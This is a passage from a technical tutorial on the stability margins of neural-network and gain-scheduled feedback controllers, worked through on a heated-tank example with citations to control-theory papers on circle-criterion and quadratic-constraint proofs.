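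The proof divides time into intervals of length 2 ln m/(λ − η) and treats the matrix as constant in each. Each interval is long enough for the decay to outweigh the amplification, and the speed limit keeps the matrix from changing much within it.

To apply the condition, an engineer needs three things:

- the largest m and smallest λ over the operating range, from the closed-loop matrix at each grid point;
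- the change in that matrix per unit of the variable that moves the operating point, such as temperature or throughput;
- the fastest rate at which that variable moves in service, from logged data or the plant's ramp limits.

Multiplying the last two gives the speed to compare with the limit.

The limit is usually much stricter than necessary. In the counterexample, m is √7 (about 2.65) and λ is 0.25, so the limit is about 0.006 per unit of time. The matrix changes at 1.5, about 250 times the limit. But the system is stable for any Ω below 0.29, which lets the matrix change about 70 times faster than the limit. Shamma and Athans explain that the condition assumes successive amplifications can always line up, which they often don't. A loop that fails the test may therefore still be stable, and the engineer then has to rely on simulation.

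The value of m also depends on the units of the states, so a better scaling can relax the limit, provided the engineer uses the same scaling at every grid point. If some scaling makes m equal to 1 at every grid point, the loop can move between those points at any speed. *Gain Scheduling Control of Gas Turbine Engines* (2012) looks for such a scaling in the form of a single Lyapunov matrix that works for an engine's linearizations at both steady and transient conditions.

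Moving the operating point also disturbs the loop. Wang, Tóth and Manchester (2019), in *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics*, write the deviation x_δ from the moving operating point as

x_δ′ = A(σ)x_δ − E(σ)σ′

where σ is the variable that sets the operating point, σ′ is its rate of change and E is the change in the resting state per unit of σ. For the tank at 60 °C without dead time, the closed-loop eigenvalue is about −0.51 per minute. If a changing load moves the resting temperature by 1 °C per minute, the actual temperature trails it by about 2 °C. A faster ramp may push the state out of the region where the local model is accurate, even if the time-varying linear model is stable.

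### The Kalman conjecture

Even with a constant load, a large disturbance takes the policy through many different slopes. The Kalman conjecture concerns stability under such changes in slope, for a linear process in a loop with a nonlinear element that has one input, one output and no memory. It says that if the loop is stable for every constant gain between 0 and k, it is also stable for any nonlinear element whose slope always lies in that range.

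The conjecture is true for processes with up to three states but false for those with four or more. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (2017) simulates a fourth-order process with an asymmetric saturation, and the loop does not appear to settle, though the paper cautions that numerical errors can complicate such simulations. All the linear dynamics in the loop count towards the order, including filters and actuators, so a practical loop can easily have four states.

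Adding dead time can make the conjecture fail for third-order processes. *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics* (2021) reports that earlier work indicates second-order processes with dead time satisfy the conjecture. It also gives what is believed to be the first third-order counterexample with dead time, a process that is stable for every constant gain below 2.0931.

The tank has one lag and a dead time, so it is simpler than those second-order processes. Its policy's slope never exceeds 4.02 kW per °C, and the loop is stable for any constant slope below 4.25. With continuous control and a constant load, the tank should therefore settle from any starting temperature, though slowly near 90 °C. This argument does not apply to a policy with memory or several inputs.

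Sampled control offers less protection. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) constructs loops that keep oscillating and cites earlier counterexamples with only two states. The tank sampled once a minute has three states, one for the temperature and two for the stored commands.

In a related conjecture, Markus and Yamabe proposed that a smooth system with an equilibrium will return to it from any starting state if the Jacobian of the whole loop is stable at every state, including states where the system is not at rest. This is true for systems with one or two state variables but false for three or more. In one counterexample, all the Jacobian's eigenvalues equal −1 at every state, yet one solution grows without limit.

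*A family of Hurwitz polynomial vector fields in $\mathbb{R}^3$* (Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo, 2026) presents three-state systems that meet the same condition but have a stable oscillation. Small disturbances return to the equilibrium, while some larger ones settle into the oscillation. So good margins on an infinitely fine grid that included every transient condition still would not prove stability. Mathematicians designed these systems to disprove the conjectures, so they do not show how often trained policies fail in this way. To rule out such a failure, an engineer needs a stability proof for the nonlinear loop itself, such as one based on the circle criterion.

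### Slowly changing inputs

Many policies also take as input a variable that describes the operating condition, such as throughput. Because this variable changes slowly, an engineer may hold it constant and compute only the policy's slope with respect to temperature. That gives the correct margin if nothing in the loop affects the throughput reading, but if the reading responds to temperature, there is a second path around the loop that the calculation leaves out.

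Suppose that at 60 °C the tank's policy reduces heating by 2 kW for each degree of warming and increases it by 1 kW for each extra kg per minute of measured flow. The flow meter's reading falls by 1.5 kg per minute for each degree of warming, although the real flow does not change. One degree of warming then reduces heating by 2 kW directly and by another 1.5 kW through the flow reading, so the total slope is −3.5 kW per °C.

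| Analysis | Loop gain K | Gain margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput reading held constant | 4 | 2.13 | 2.7 min |
| Both readings included | 7 | 1.21 | 0.47 min |

The full Jacobian includes the extra path as long as the process model lists the throughput reading as an output that depends on temperature. In the linear process model's notation, J is [−2 1] and C contains the temperature sensitivities of the two readings, 1 and −1.5, so JC is −3.5. If throughput itself changes with temperature, and not just the reading, the model also needs the effect of throughput on the heat load.

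Control engineers call such extra slopes hidden coupling terms. They can cancel the feedback completely. MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* uses the process x′ = −x + u with the measurement y = tanh x. Holding x at a resting value x_e requires u = x_e. The control law u = x_e − (x − x_e) makes deviations decay at a rate of 2 as long as x_e is constant. But if the controller continually calculates x_e from the current measurement, x_e always equals x. The correction −(x − x_e) is then zero, which leaves u = x and x′ = 0, so deviations never decay.

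Wang and colleagues give a general expression for these hidden coupling terms, which contains the slopes of both the resting state and the resting input. *Handling Hidden Coupling Terms in Gain-Scheduling Control Design* notes that designers generally neglect the terms, although these can seriously degrade or destabilize the real loop. A network trained to imitate a scheduled controller could reproduce them, so the engineer should not reuse the gains from the original design.

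### Margins along a trajectory

Some systems, such as a rocket during launch or a robot arm during a movement, never settle at an operating point over the period that matters. Seiler, Moore and colleagues developed a method for these cases in *Finite Horizon Robustness Analysis of LTV Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017; published in *Automatica* in 2019). The method linearizes the system around a planned trajectory from time 0 to T, which gives matrices that change with time.

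Stability in the usual sense is not very informative over a finite time, because the state of a linear system with bounded matrices cannot grow to infinity in that time. The system can still end up far from its target. Seiler and colleagues therefore calculate how far disturbances can push the system off its trajectory when part of the model is uncertain. The uncertain part can be an unknown linear element of limited gain, a time delay or a saturation, and the method represents it by an inequality between its input and output, called an integral quadratic constraint.

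One of the results is a number γ with the guarantee

size of the error at time T ≤ γ × size of the disturbance

for every disturbance and every uncertain element that satisfies the inequality, provided the system starts on the trajectory. The size of the disturbance is the square root of its squared magnitude integrated over the whole period. Unlike a gain or phase margin, γ should be small.

Their example is a two-link robot arm that follows a set path for 5 seconds. They linearized the arm at 200 points in time and designed a conventional feedback law with time-varying gains. They allowed for an unknown linear element with a gain of up to 0.8 at the joint between the links. They measured the error as the combined deviation of the two joint angles at the end of the movement.

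| Controller | Guaranteed γ |
|---|---|
| Planned torques only | 941.6 |
| With feedback | 0.0592 |

With feedback, a disturbance of size 5 could therefore cause a final error of up to 0.30 radians (about 17°). Seiler and colleagues also tried 100 random versions of the uncertain element. The worst gave a γ of 0.0577, so the guaranteed value is at most about 3 per cent too high for the linearized arm.

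For a neural-network policy, the Jacobian at each moment along the trajectory replaces the feedback gains. To get something closer to a margin, the engineer can also increase the permitted uncertainty until the guaranteed error reaches the largest acceptable value. The guarantee covers only the linearized system, so the engineer should replay the worst uncertainty and disturbance in the nonlinear simulator. *Finite Horizon Robust Synthesis Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Buch and Seiler, 2020) uses the same kind of analysis to design controllers, alternating between improving the controller and recalculating its worst case.

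### Choosing the grid spacing

The grid should be fine enough that the margin at each point covers how much the loop changes by halfway to the next point. For the tank, only the policy's slope changes, so the engineer can compare that change with the gain range that the disk margin guarantees. At 60 °C this range is 0.52 to 1.94, which covers the slopes from about 52 to 71 °C. At 90 °C it is 0.95 to 1.05, which covers about 2 °C on either side. A spacing of 10 °C may be enough around 60 °C, but around 90 °C, where the margin is thin, the points should be no more than about 4 °C apart.

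With several states, the engineer can compare the closed-loop matrices at neighbouring points. Shamma and Athans use a lemma that guarantees a stable loop stays stable under any change to its matrix smaller than λ/m, however fast the change. The operating point can therefore move at any speed near a grid point, provided the matrix stays within λ/m of its value there. Moving from one grid point to another still requires the slow-variation condition or a simulation.

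The Jacobian usually doesn't change fastest where the gain is highest. The tank's slope peaks at 90 °C but changes fastest near 83 and 97 °C, by about 0.3 kW per °C for each degree. To find such places, the engineer can start with a coarse grid, compute the Jacobian at the middle of each interval, and split the interval if the result differs much from the values at its ends. A narrow peak can fall between all three points, so the engineer should also scan the slope along lines through the operating range.

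For a policy with many inputs, the engineer can compute the Jacobian at every sample of a logged transient, plot its change between consecutive samples, and add grid points where it is largest. This also finds input combinations that occur only while the process is moving. A ReLU network's Jacobian jumps at the network's kinks however fine the grid is, so the engineer needs the margins on both sides of a kink.

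The grid must also cover changes in the process. In Bernhardsson and Åström's model of a mixing tank, the time constant and the dead time are inversely proportional to the flow. If the controller is a fixed gain acting continuously, doubling the flow leaves the gain margin unchanged but halves the delay margin. A grid that varied only the concentration would not show this change.

Finally, the engineer should simulate moves between grid points, using setpoint and load ramps in both directions at the fastest rate expected in service and somewhat faster. Cyclic load changes are also worth testing, especially at about twice the frequency at which the loop tends to oscillate. For the tank near 90 °C, this is a period of just under 4 minutes.

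## Stability proofs that cover the whole neural network

A stability proof covers every condition that satisfies its assumptions, while simulated ramps and load cycles test only the conditions the engineer thought to try. For a policy with one input, one output and no memory, the simplest proof needs little more than the disk margin.

### From the disk margin to the circle criterion

As before, let g(e) be the reduction in heating when the temperature is e degrees above its resting value. Suppose the ratio g(e)/e always lies between two positive numbers, k₁ and k₂. The policy's curve then lies in a region between two straight lines through the operating point, which control engineers call a sector. Let c be the midpoint of k₁ and k₂, and r half the distance between them. The policy is then a constant gain c plus a remainder of size at most r|e|.

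The remainder acts on the loop like a disturbance, and its effect on the temperature passes through P/(1 + cP). Deviations die out if the loop is stable with the constant gain c and

r |P(jω)/(1 + cP(jω))| < 1

at every frequency, because the remainder's effect then shrinks with each trip around the loop. This argument is the small-gain theorem. It uses only the size of the remainder at each moment, so the ratio may change with the error, with time, or with both.

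Rearranging the inequality shows that the curve of P(jω) must stay outside the disk whose edge crosses the real axis at −1/k₁ and −1/k₂. This is the circle criterion, and the disk margin excludes the same disk. A disk margin calculated from the linear model therefore also covers every nonlinear or time-varying gain within its range.

At 60 °C the tank's local gain is 2 kW per °C, and its disk margin guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.52 to 1.94. Multiplying the gain by these factors (before rounding) gives a sector from about 1.03 to 3.87 kW per °C. Any policy whose ratio stays in that sector returns the tank to 60 °C from every starting temperature. The earlier piecewise-linear policy, with slopes of 2 and 5, leaves the sector once the error exceeds 2.7 °C, and its ratio approaches 5 for large errors. The criterion therefore can't establish whether that policy is stable. With an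 outer slope of 3.8, the policy would satisfy the criterion.

The tank's own tanh policy also leaves this sector, because its ratio falls below 1.03 when the tank is more than 19 °C too cold. But the engineer can get a different sector by choosing a different skew. If the lower limit is zero, the disk becomes a half-plane and the upper limit falls to 3.51. The policy's ratio, measured relative to 60 °C, is always positive and never exceeds 2.27, so the tank returns to 60 °C from any starting temperature.

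At 90 °C the ratio is 4.02 for small errors, which is too high for a sector that starts at zero. An upper limit of 4.02 requires a lower limit of at least 1.86, and the policy meets both only between about 50 and 111 °C. So the proof would also have to show that the temperature never leaves this range.

### Bounding each neuron

A policy with several inputs has no single ratio g(e)/e, so Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, bound each neuron instead. Their method finds part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its operating point.

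The first step in these proofs is to separate the activation functions from the rest of the network. Let v be the list of inputs to all the activation functions and w the list of their outputs. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so the policy can be written as a fixed linear map together with the relation w = tanh(v).

They then replace tanh with an inequality. If Δv and Δw are one neuron's deviations from its resting input and output, and the ratio Δw/Δv lies between α and β, then

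(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

This quadratic constraint replaces the neuron in the proof. (The α here is unrelated to the disk margin.) For tanh, the limits 0 and 1 always hold, but they are often too loose. The tank's two neurons contribute slopes of at most 2 and 4 kW per °C, so limits of 0 and 1 allow any total from 0 to 6. A constant slope of 6 makes the tank unstable, so no proof based on these limits can succeed, even though the real policy is stable.

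The ratio has narrower limits if the neuron's input stays close to its resting value. For a neuron that rests at zero and whose input stays within ±0.5, the ratio lies between 0.92 and 1. At 60 °C, with the temperature within 10 °C of its target, the ratio is between 0.76 and 1 for the tank's first neuron and between 0.004 and 0.031 for its second. The total slope is then between 1.54 and 2.12 kW per °C.

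In a deeper network, the engineer chooses a range only for the first layer's inputs. That range limits the first layer's outputs, which limit the second layer's inputs, and so on. The calculation assumes the worst combination of outputs at each layer, so the limits generally become looser with depth.

The final step is a search for a Lyapunov function, V = (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*), where x\* is the resting state and P is now a positive definite matrix, not the process. The solver looks for P and a non-negative weight λᵢ for each neuron such that

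V(next step) − V(now) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for every deviation other than zero. The sum can't be negative, so V must fall at every step. The condition is a linear matrix inequality: a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns P and λᵢ must be negative definite. Such problems are convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a merely local one. They belong to a class called semidefinite programs.

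The neuron limits hold only while the first-layer inputs stay in the chosen range. Yin and colleagues therefore add the condition

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ (half-width of the range for neuron i)²

where Wᵢ is neuron i's row of first-layer weights. It keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the region where the limits are valid. Since V falls at every step, a state that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, and the ellipsoid is part of the region of attraction. The solver minimizes the trace of P, which tends to make the ellipsoid large. The engineer has to try several ranges, because a wider range leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but loosens the limits.

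The same inequality can include errors in the process model. The engineer describes each error, such as an uncertain delay, saturation or unmodelled dynamics, with an integral quadratic constraint and adds the constraint to the sum.

### A pendulum and a steering controller

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated loops. The controller in each was a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning and run every 0.02 seconds.

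The first process is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 metres. The torque from gravity is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright, so the process is nonlinear. The analysis treats the difference θ − sin θ as a model error, which lies between 0 and 0.76 times θ for angles up to 2.5 radians. With first-layer inputs limited to ±0.5, the solver found a certified ellipse of starting angles and velocities. Limits of 0 and 1 cannot work here because they allow every neuron's output to stay constant, and the pendulum falls without control.

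The second process is steering a car at 28 metres per second around a curve with a constant radius of 200 metres. Its four states are the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and the rates of change of both. The proof covers the ±30° steering limit and any linear actuator error of up to 10 per cent of the steering command. Tolerating this error is equivalent to a disk margin of at least 0.1 with a skew of −1, which covers gain factors from 0.9 to 1.1 or phase changes of up to 5.7°. The margin holds throughout a four-dimensional ellipsoid of starting states, unlike one calculated from a Jacobian.

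Yin and colleagues plotted the certified regions but did not give their sizes or search for the largest actuator error the proof could cover. The examples therefore show that the method works on networks of 64 neurons, but not how much of the true region or margin it certifies.

### Training a network to keep a certified disk margin

In his 2020 slides, Seiler noted that the version with model errors can compute disk margins for neural-network controllers. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler developed this idea in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*. They used the same disk D(α, σ) but let the perturbation δ be any system, linear or not, whose output energy is less than α² times its input energy. They then wrote one linear matrix inequality that combines this bound with the limits of 0 and 1 for each neuron. Bisecting on α gives the largest disk margin the inequality can certify for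 a given network.

They also used the inequality during training, which alternates between two steps:

- Reinforcement learning changes the weights to increase the reward.
- A solver checks whether the new network still has the required disk margin. If it can't certify the margin, it moves the weights to a nearby network that it can certify.

The second step is difficult because the weights multiply the unknowns of the proof, which makes the problem nonconvex. A change of variables removes most of these products, and the method holds the remaining unknowns fixed during each correction.

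The task was to control a cart carrying a flexible metal rod, using only a measurement of the position of the rod's tip. The certified network had 16 tanh neurons and two memory states, and its required disk margin was 0.353 with zero skew, which guarantees 3 dB of gain and 20° of phase. Junnarkar and colleagues trained each type of controller three times. The highest possible reward was 4,000:

| Controller | Certified disk margin | Approximate reward |
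|---|---|---|
| Two types of neural network, trained for reward alone | none | 3,000 |
| Neural network with the margin enforced | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Linear controller with the margin enforced | 0.353 | 1,500 |

Enforcing the margin reduced the reward by a quarter, but the certified network still received one and a half times the reward of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The paper does not report the other two networks' margins, so readers can't compare the lost reward with the gain in robustness.

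The certificate applies to a simpler model than the one simulated. Training used the flexible rod, but the proof treats the cart and rod as a single rigid mass and omits the 20 N force limit. With the published masses and damping and the usual stiffness of steel, the rod resonates near 240 radians per second. At that frequency, its tip moves about 30 times as far as the rigid model predicts, while the certified disk allows a factor of only 1.43. The loop may well still be stable if its gain is low there, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

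With neuron limits of 0 and 1, the proof holds for every starting state. However, the linear part of the controller has to stabilize the cart by itself, because these limits include a network whose neurons all output zero. The network used in this work has such a linear path from measurement to command. An ordinary feedforward network has none, so it could not pass this test on a process that needs feedback to be stable.

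*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses similar inequalities for networks in which neurons can feed one another in a loop. Each neuron can have its own upper and lower slope limits, and the theorems guarantee that deviations decay exponentially.

### Proofs from recorded data

All of these proofs need a model of the process. *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu) keeps the known network but replaces the process matrices with recorded states and commands. For a linear process with n states and m commands, n + m time steps of data are enough. For the pendulum, that is three steps, or 0.06 seconds.

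They used the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues, with the pendulum linearized and the motor torque limited to 0.7 newton-metres. The certified ellipse had an area of 1.76 (in radians times radians per second) with perfect data and 1.42 with noisy data. The area is smaller with noise because many processes could have produced the same recording, and the proof has to cover all of them. The combined noise over the three steps was very small, at most about 0.0007, which would be 0.04° if it were all in the angle.

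An engineer must also be able to separate the effect of the command from the effect of the state in the recording. This is hard near an operating point, because a policy without memory is almost linear there and each command is nearly a fixed combination of the states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop data may not be informative enough. An engineer could solve this by adding a test signal to the command, as when measuring L.

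In *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Ren and Quan define a gain margin and a time-delay margin for the nonlinear loop itself. The state must settle from every starting point under any change in gain or delay smaller than the corresponding margin. Their controller, which is not a neural network, splits the process into a linear part and a nonlinear part and controls each separately. The loop remains stable under a change if the linear part's response to the nonlinear part's command is small enough to satisfy the small-gain theorem.

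In the paper's example with one input, the linear part alone has infinite gain and phase margins. The whole loop has a calculated gain margin of 0.428, so the gain may rise or fall by 42.8 per cent, and a calculated delay margin of 0.22 seconds. The frequency sweep gave a gain margin of 0.45 and a delay margin of 0.20 seconds. In an example with two inputs, the calculated gain margin was 0.17 and the sweep gave 0.19, while both methods gave a delay margin of 0.08 seconds. The sweep's gain margin is slightly larger than the calculated one in both examples, so an engineer should not treat a sweep value as a guaranteed lower bound.

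In another of their examples, a loop with large linear margins diverges after a large disturbance. The process is

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = x₂ + x₂² + u

and a linear controller stabilizes it around zero. Ren and Quan report infinite gain and phase margins for the outer part of this controller. (The phase margin is actually about 137°, by calculation from their gains.) The loop settles from the starting state (3, 3) but diverges from (4, 4). The equations show why: the closed loop has a second resting state near (4.9, −4.9).

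These margins apply to the nonlinear loop, but the method is hard to use with an existing neural-network policy. The controller has to contain the process's linear matrices and its nonlinear terms, so only the margin measurement is data-driven. A trained policy also does not usually divide into the two parts the method requires.

### A formula for positive systems

For some processes, a formula can replace the semidefinite program. *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues, 2025) studies positive systems, whose states never become negative if they start non-negative and receive non-negative inputs. Many population and economic models have this property.

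They bound the whole network between two matrices of slopes, Σ₁ and Σ₂, instead of bounding each neuron. In x′ = Ax + BΦ(Cx), where Φ is the network, B and C must have no negative entries. The loop is stable from every non-negative starting state if A + BΣ₁C has no negative entries off its diagonal and A + BΣ₂C is stable. The process matrix A can then change by DΔE, for any Δ smaller than

1/‖E(A + BΣ₂C)⁻¹D‖

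where D and E are non-negative matrices that specify which parts of A are uncertain. This takes one matrix inversion, so it is practical for much larger systems than the methods based on matrix inequalities.

The sign conditions exclude many ordinary control loops. If the tank's model includes the heater's warm-up lag, a higher temperature has to reduce the heater's output, which puts a negative entry off the diagonal. Positive linear systems also never lose stability through a growing oscillation alone, because their least stable eigenvalue is always real. The formula therefore doesn't help with delayed overcorrection, which limits the tank's gain.

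### The cost of a proof

The proofs by Yin and colleagues and by Junnarkar and colleagues require a linear process model and a bound on everything the model leaves out. Finding a bound that covers the process is often the hardest part, as with the flexible rod. A process whose dynamics change substantially across its operating range needs either wide bounds, which may make the proof fail, or a separate proof for each region.

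Network size also limits these proofs. The matrix inequality has roughly one row for each process state and each neuron, so most of the rows usually come from neurons. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same is true of their data-based version. For the pendulum network the matrix has about 70 rows, which a desktop computer handles easily. The computation in each solver step grows at least with the cube of the number of rows, so a network with ten times as many neurons needs at least a thousand times as much per step. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues make a similar criticism of these methods. Networks that process camera images are far larger than any of the examples here.

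The certified margin can also be much smaller than the true one. For the tank at 60 °C with continuous control, the circle criterion gives these results for different bounds on the same policy:

| What the calculation assumes about the policy | Range of slopes or ratios (kW per °C) | Largest certified gain factor |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian only, small deviations | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| Whole policy, within 10 °C of the target | 1.54 to 2.04 | 2.04 |
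| Each neuron separately, within 10 °C | 1.54 to 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Whole policy, any temperature | 0 to 2.27 | 1.55 |
| Each neuron separately, any temperature | 0 to 6 | none |

The rows for 10 °C hold only if the temperature stays in that range, which the region-of-attraction calculation would have to establish. Within that range, the proven margin is only slightly smaller than the linear margin. Covering every temperature reduces it much more, and bounding the neurons separately makes the proof fail. Separate bounds allow both neurons to be steep at once, although the second reaches its steepest slope near 90 °C, where the first is almost flat.

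*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) explains this loss in general terms. Quadratic constraints describe a network only approximately, so a certificate based on them must hold for a large set of networks. Sum-of-squares methods, which search for polynomial Lyapunov functions, can describe some networks exactly, so they need to prove stability only for the actual network. Detailleur and colleagues also list methods that compute an outer bound on the states a loop can reach, and methods that compare the network with a controller already known to be robust.

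A quadratic-constraint proof can certify a much smaller region of states than another method. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* studies a pendulum with an uncertain input gain, using α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a network's output over small regions of its input and subdivides the regions where the bounds are too loose. Before any adversarial training, the certified region had an area of 6.0 rad²/s, 7.6 times the area from the baseline method based on matrix inequalities. This is one example with two states, and subdividing the input space takes much more computation as the number of states grows.

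Several refinements can reduce the loss while still using quadratic constraints. Yin and colleagues suggest also limiting the slope of each activation function between any two inputs, not only between an input and the resting point. These limits link a neuron's outputs at successive time steps and different neurons at the same step. Each added constraint gives the solver more unknowns.

If the solver finds no proof, the loop may still be stable. As a quick check, the engineer can replace the policy, or each neuron, with constant slopes at the ends of the assumed range and calculate whether the resulting linear loop is stable. If any combination of slopes makes the loop unstable, no proof based on those bounds can succeed, and the engineer has to tighten the bounds or cover a smaller region.

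## Setting a margin requirement and raising a margin that falls short

After calculating, measuring or proving a margin, the engineer decides whether it is large enough. The customary requirements are a starting point, but a requirement based on the known errors of the process is better.

### Customary requirements

The usual flight-control requirement is a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45°. It comes from US military specifications of the 1970s, which chose values in the range that earlier successful aircraft had used. They applied 6 dB and 45° only to a middle band of frequencies, and asked for more at high frequencies, where models are less accurate:

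| Frequency of the motion | Gain margin | Phase margin | Disk margin that guarantees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 hertz | 4.5 dB | 30° | 0.54 |
| From 0.06 hertz to the first structural vibration | 6 dB | 45° | 0.83 |
| Above the first structural vibration | 8 dB | 60° | 1.15 |

These values applied at normal operating speeds, and smaller ones applied at the aircraft's limit speed. A manufacturer could instead derive its own margins from expected tolerances, ageing and wear, but they had to be at least half the standard values. SAE's Aerospace Standard AS94900, for piloted military aircraft, has its own table of gain and phase margins.

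Process control has several customary margin requirements. The Ziegler-Nichols tuning rule, published in 1942, sets a proportional controller's gain to half the value at which the loop oscillates, which gives a gain margin of 2. O'Reilly's *M6.4. Ziegler-Nichols Tuning* describes the rule's settings as generally not very robust. The tank policy almost follows this rule at 60 °C, where its local gain is 2.04 kW per °C, close to half its limit of 4.25. MathWorks suggests a gain margin of at least 3 with a phase margin between 30° and 60°. Another common recommendation is at least 2.5 for the gain margin and 60° for the phase margin.

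Other engineers limit the peak of the sensitivity function instead. *Optimal PI and PID Control of First-Order Plus Delay Processes* (Grimholt and Skogestad, 2018) treats this peak as a tuning parameter and looks for the controller that handles disturbances best at each value. Its process model has the same form as the tank's. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) limits the peak of |S| to 1.7 and the peak of |T| to 1.3.

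### Converting a requirement to a disk margin

With σ = 0, the smallest disk margin that guarantees each kind of requirement is:

- 2(g − 1)/(g + 1) for a gain margin of g in both directions;
- 2 tan(φ/2) for a phase margin of φ;
- 1/(M − ½) for a peak of at most M in |S| or |T|.

The last formula follows from α_max = 1/‖S − ½‖∞, because |S| and |T| each exceed |S − ½| by at most ½.

| Requirement | Disk margin that guarantees it |
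|---|---|
| Gain margin of 2 (6 dB) | 0.67 |
| Phase margin of 45° | 0.83 |
| Peak of \|S\| at most 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Gain margin of 3 and phase margin of 30° | 1.00 |
| Gain margin of 2.5 and phase margin of 60° | 1.15 |
| Peak of \|T\| at most 1.3 | 1.25 |

A loop with a disk margin of 0.83 has a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45°, but a loop with those gain and phase margins may have a much smaller disk margin, as the seventh-order example showed. Together, the two peak limits do guarantee a minimum disk margin. Since S − ½ is half the difference between S and T, its size is at most (1.7 + 1.3)/2 = 1.5, so the disk margin is at least 0.67. The limits also guarantee a phase margin of 45° and an upper gain margin of 2.4, so any loop that meets them also meets the flight-control rule.

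### Matching the requirement to the process

A fixed rule cannot account for how well the engineer knows the process. For the hard disk drives whose measurements depart from the design model at high frequencies, Seiler and colleagues say that a margin of 45° might be enough if the loop's bandwidth stays below 2 to 3 radians per second (on their normalized scale), where the model is accurate. A faster loop would need a larger margin. As an alternative, they describe finding the smallest disk that covers the known errors and checking that the loop's disk margin is at least that large.

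Suppose the tank's heater delivers between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected heat, and the dead time may be up to half a minute longer than in the model. At frequency ω, the error is a factor f = ge^(−jωτ), with g between 0.8 and 1.2 and τ between 0 and 0.5. The disk margin needed to cover it is the largest value of 2|f − 1|/|f + 1|:

| Frequency (radians per minute) | Margin needed | Margin available at 60 °C | Margin available at 90 °C |
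|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 1.11 | 2.68 | 3.46 |

The required margin rises with frequency because a given delay causes more phase lag at higher frequencies. At much higher frequencies, the lag exceeds what the disk covers, but the loop's gain there is too low for any phase shift to cause instability. At 60 °C the loop can easily tolerate the assumed errors, although its overall disk margin of 0.62 is below the 0.83 that guarantees 6 dB and 45°. At 90 °C it cannot tolerate them. If the engineer has no estimate of the process errors, the fixed rule is the safer choice.

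### A report for the heated tank

A margin report should contain enough detail for another engineer to repeat the work. For the tank, the process model is 2e^(−2s)/(10s + 1), with time in minutes, and the loop break is at the heating command. The policy acts continuously except where noted in the table. The margins here are calculated from unrounded slopes, so some are slightly smaller than in the earlier tables.

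| | 60 °C | 90 °C | 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat load (kW) | 79.8 | 5.1 | −49.8 |
| Resting command (kW) | 109.8 | 50.1 | 10.2 |
| Local gain (kW per °C) | 2.04 | 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Stable without added gain or delay | yes | yes | yes |
| Gain margin, linear | 2.08 (6.4 dB) | 1.06 (0.5 dB) | 108 (41 dB) |
| Frequency at the gain limit (radians per minute) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gain limit from injection | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | above 10 |
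| Estimated gain margin for a 5 °C swing | 2.20 | 1.12 | 95 |
| Phase margin | 59° | 6° | infinite |
| Delay margin (minutes) | 2.6 | 0.13 | infinite |
| Crossover frequency (radians per minute) | 0.40 | 0.80 | none |
| Disk margin, σ = 0 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Frequency at the disk margin (radians per minute) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Gain margin if sampled once a minute | 1.66 (4.4 dB) | unstable | 86 |
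| Share of a lasting disturbance removed | 80% | 89% | 7% |
| Verdict on 6 dB and 45°, continuous control | pass | fail | pass, but check control |

The injection results are ranges predicted from the linear growth rates for three-hour simulations without noise. At 60 °C, for example, a disturbance of 0.1 °C should shrink tenfold within three hours at a gain of 2.0 and grow tenfold at 2.2. At 120 °C the highest gain tried is 10. The describing-function estimates for a 5 °C swing are close to the linear margins at 60 and 90 °C, so the slope describes the policy reasonably well over that range.

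The policy as a whole fails the margin requirement because it fails at 90 °C. Averaging the three linear gain margins would hide this failure, since their mean is 37. For this process the gain margin is 4.25 divided by the local gain, so scanning the policy's slope reveals the whole failing range, from about 81 to 98 °C.

At 120 °C the engineer needs a second requirement, because the policy meets the margin requirement there by doing almost nothing. If the second requirement is to remove at least half of a lasting disturbance, the policy needs a local gain of at least 0.5 kW per °C. It meets both requirements from about 47 to 81 °C and from 98 to 107 °C, but not at 120 °C. The engineer also has to confirm that the process is stable without control at 120 °C, because otherwise the loop has no margin there.

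### Reducing delay, gain or bandwidth

Removing unnecessary delay is often the best first step because it doesn't weaken the policy. If the controller samples once a minute, the tank fails the 6 dB requirement even at 60 °C. Sampling every 5 seconds would raise the gain margin at that temperature to about 2.04, which just meets the requirement.

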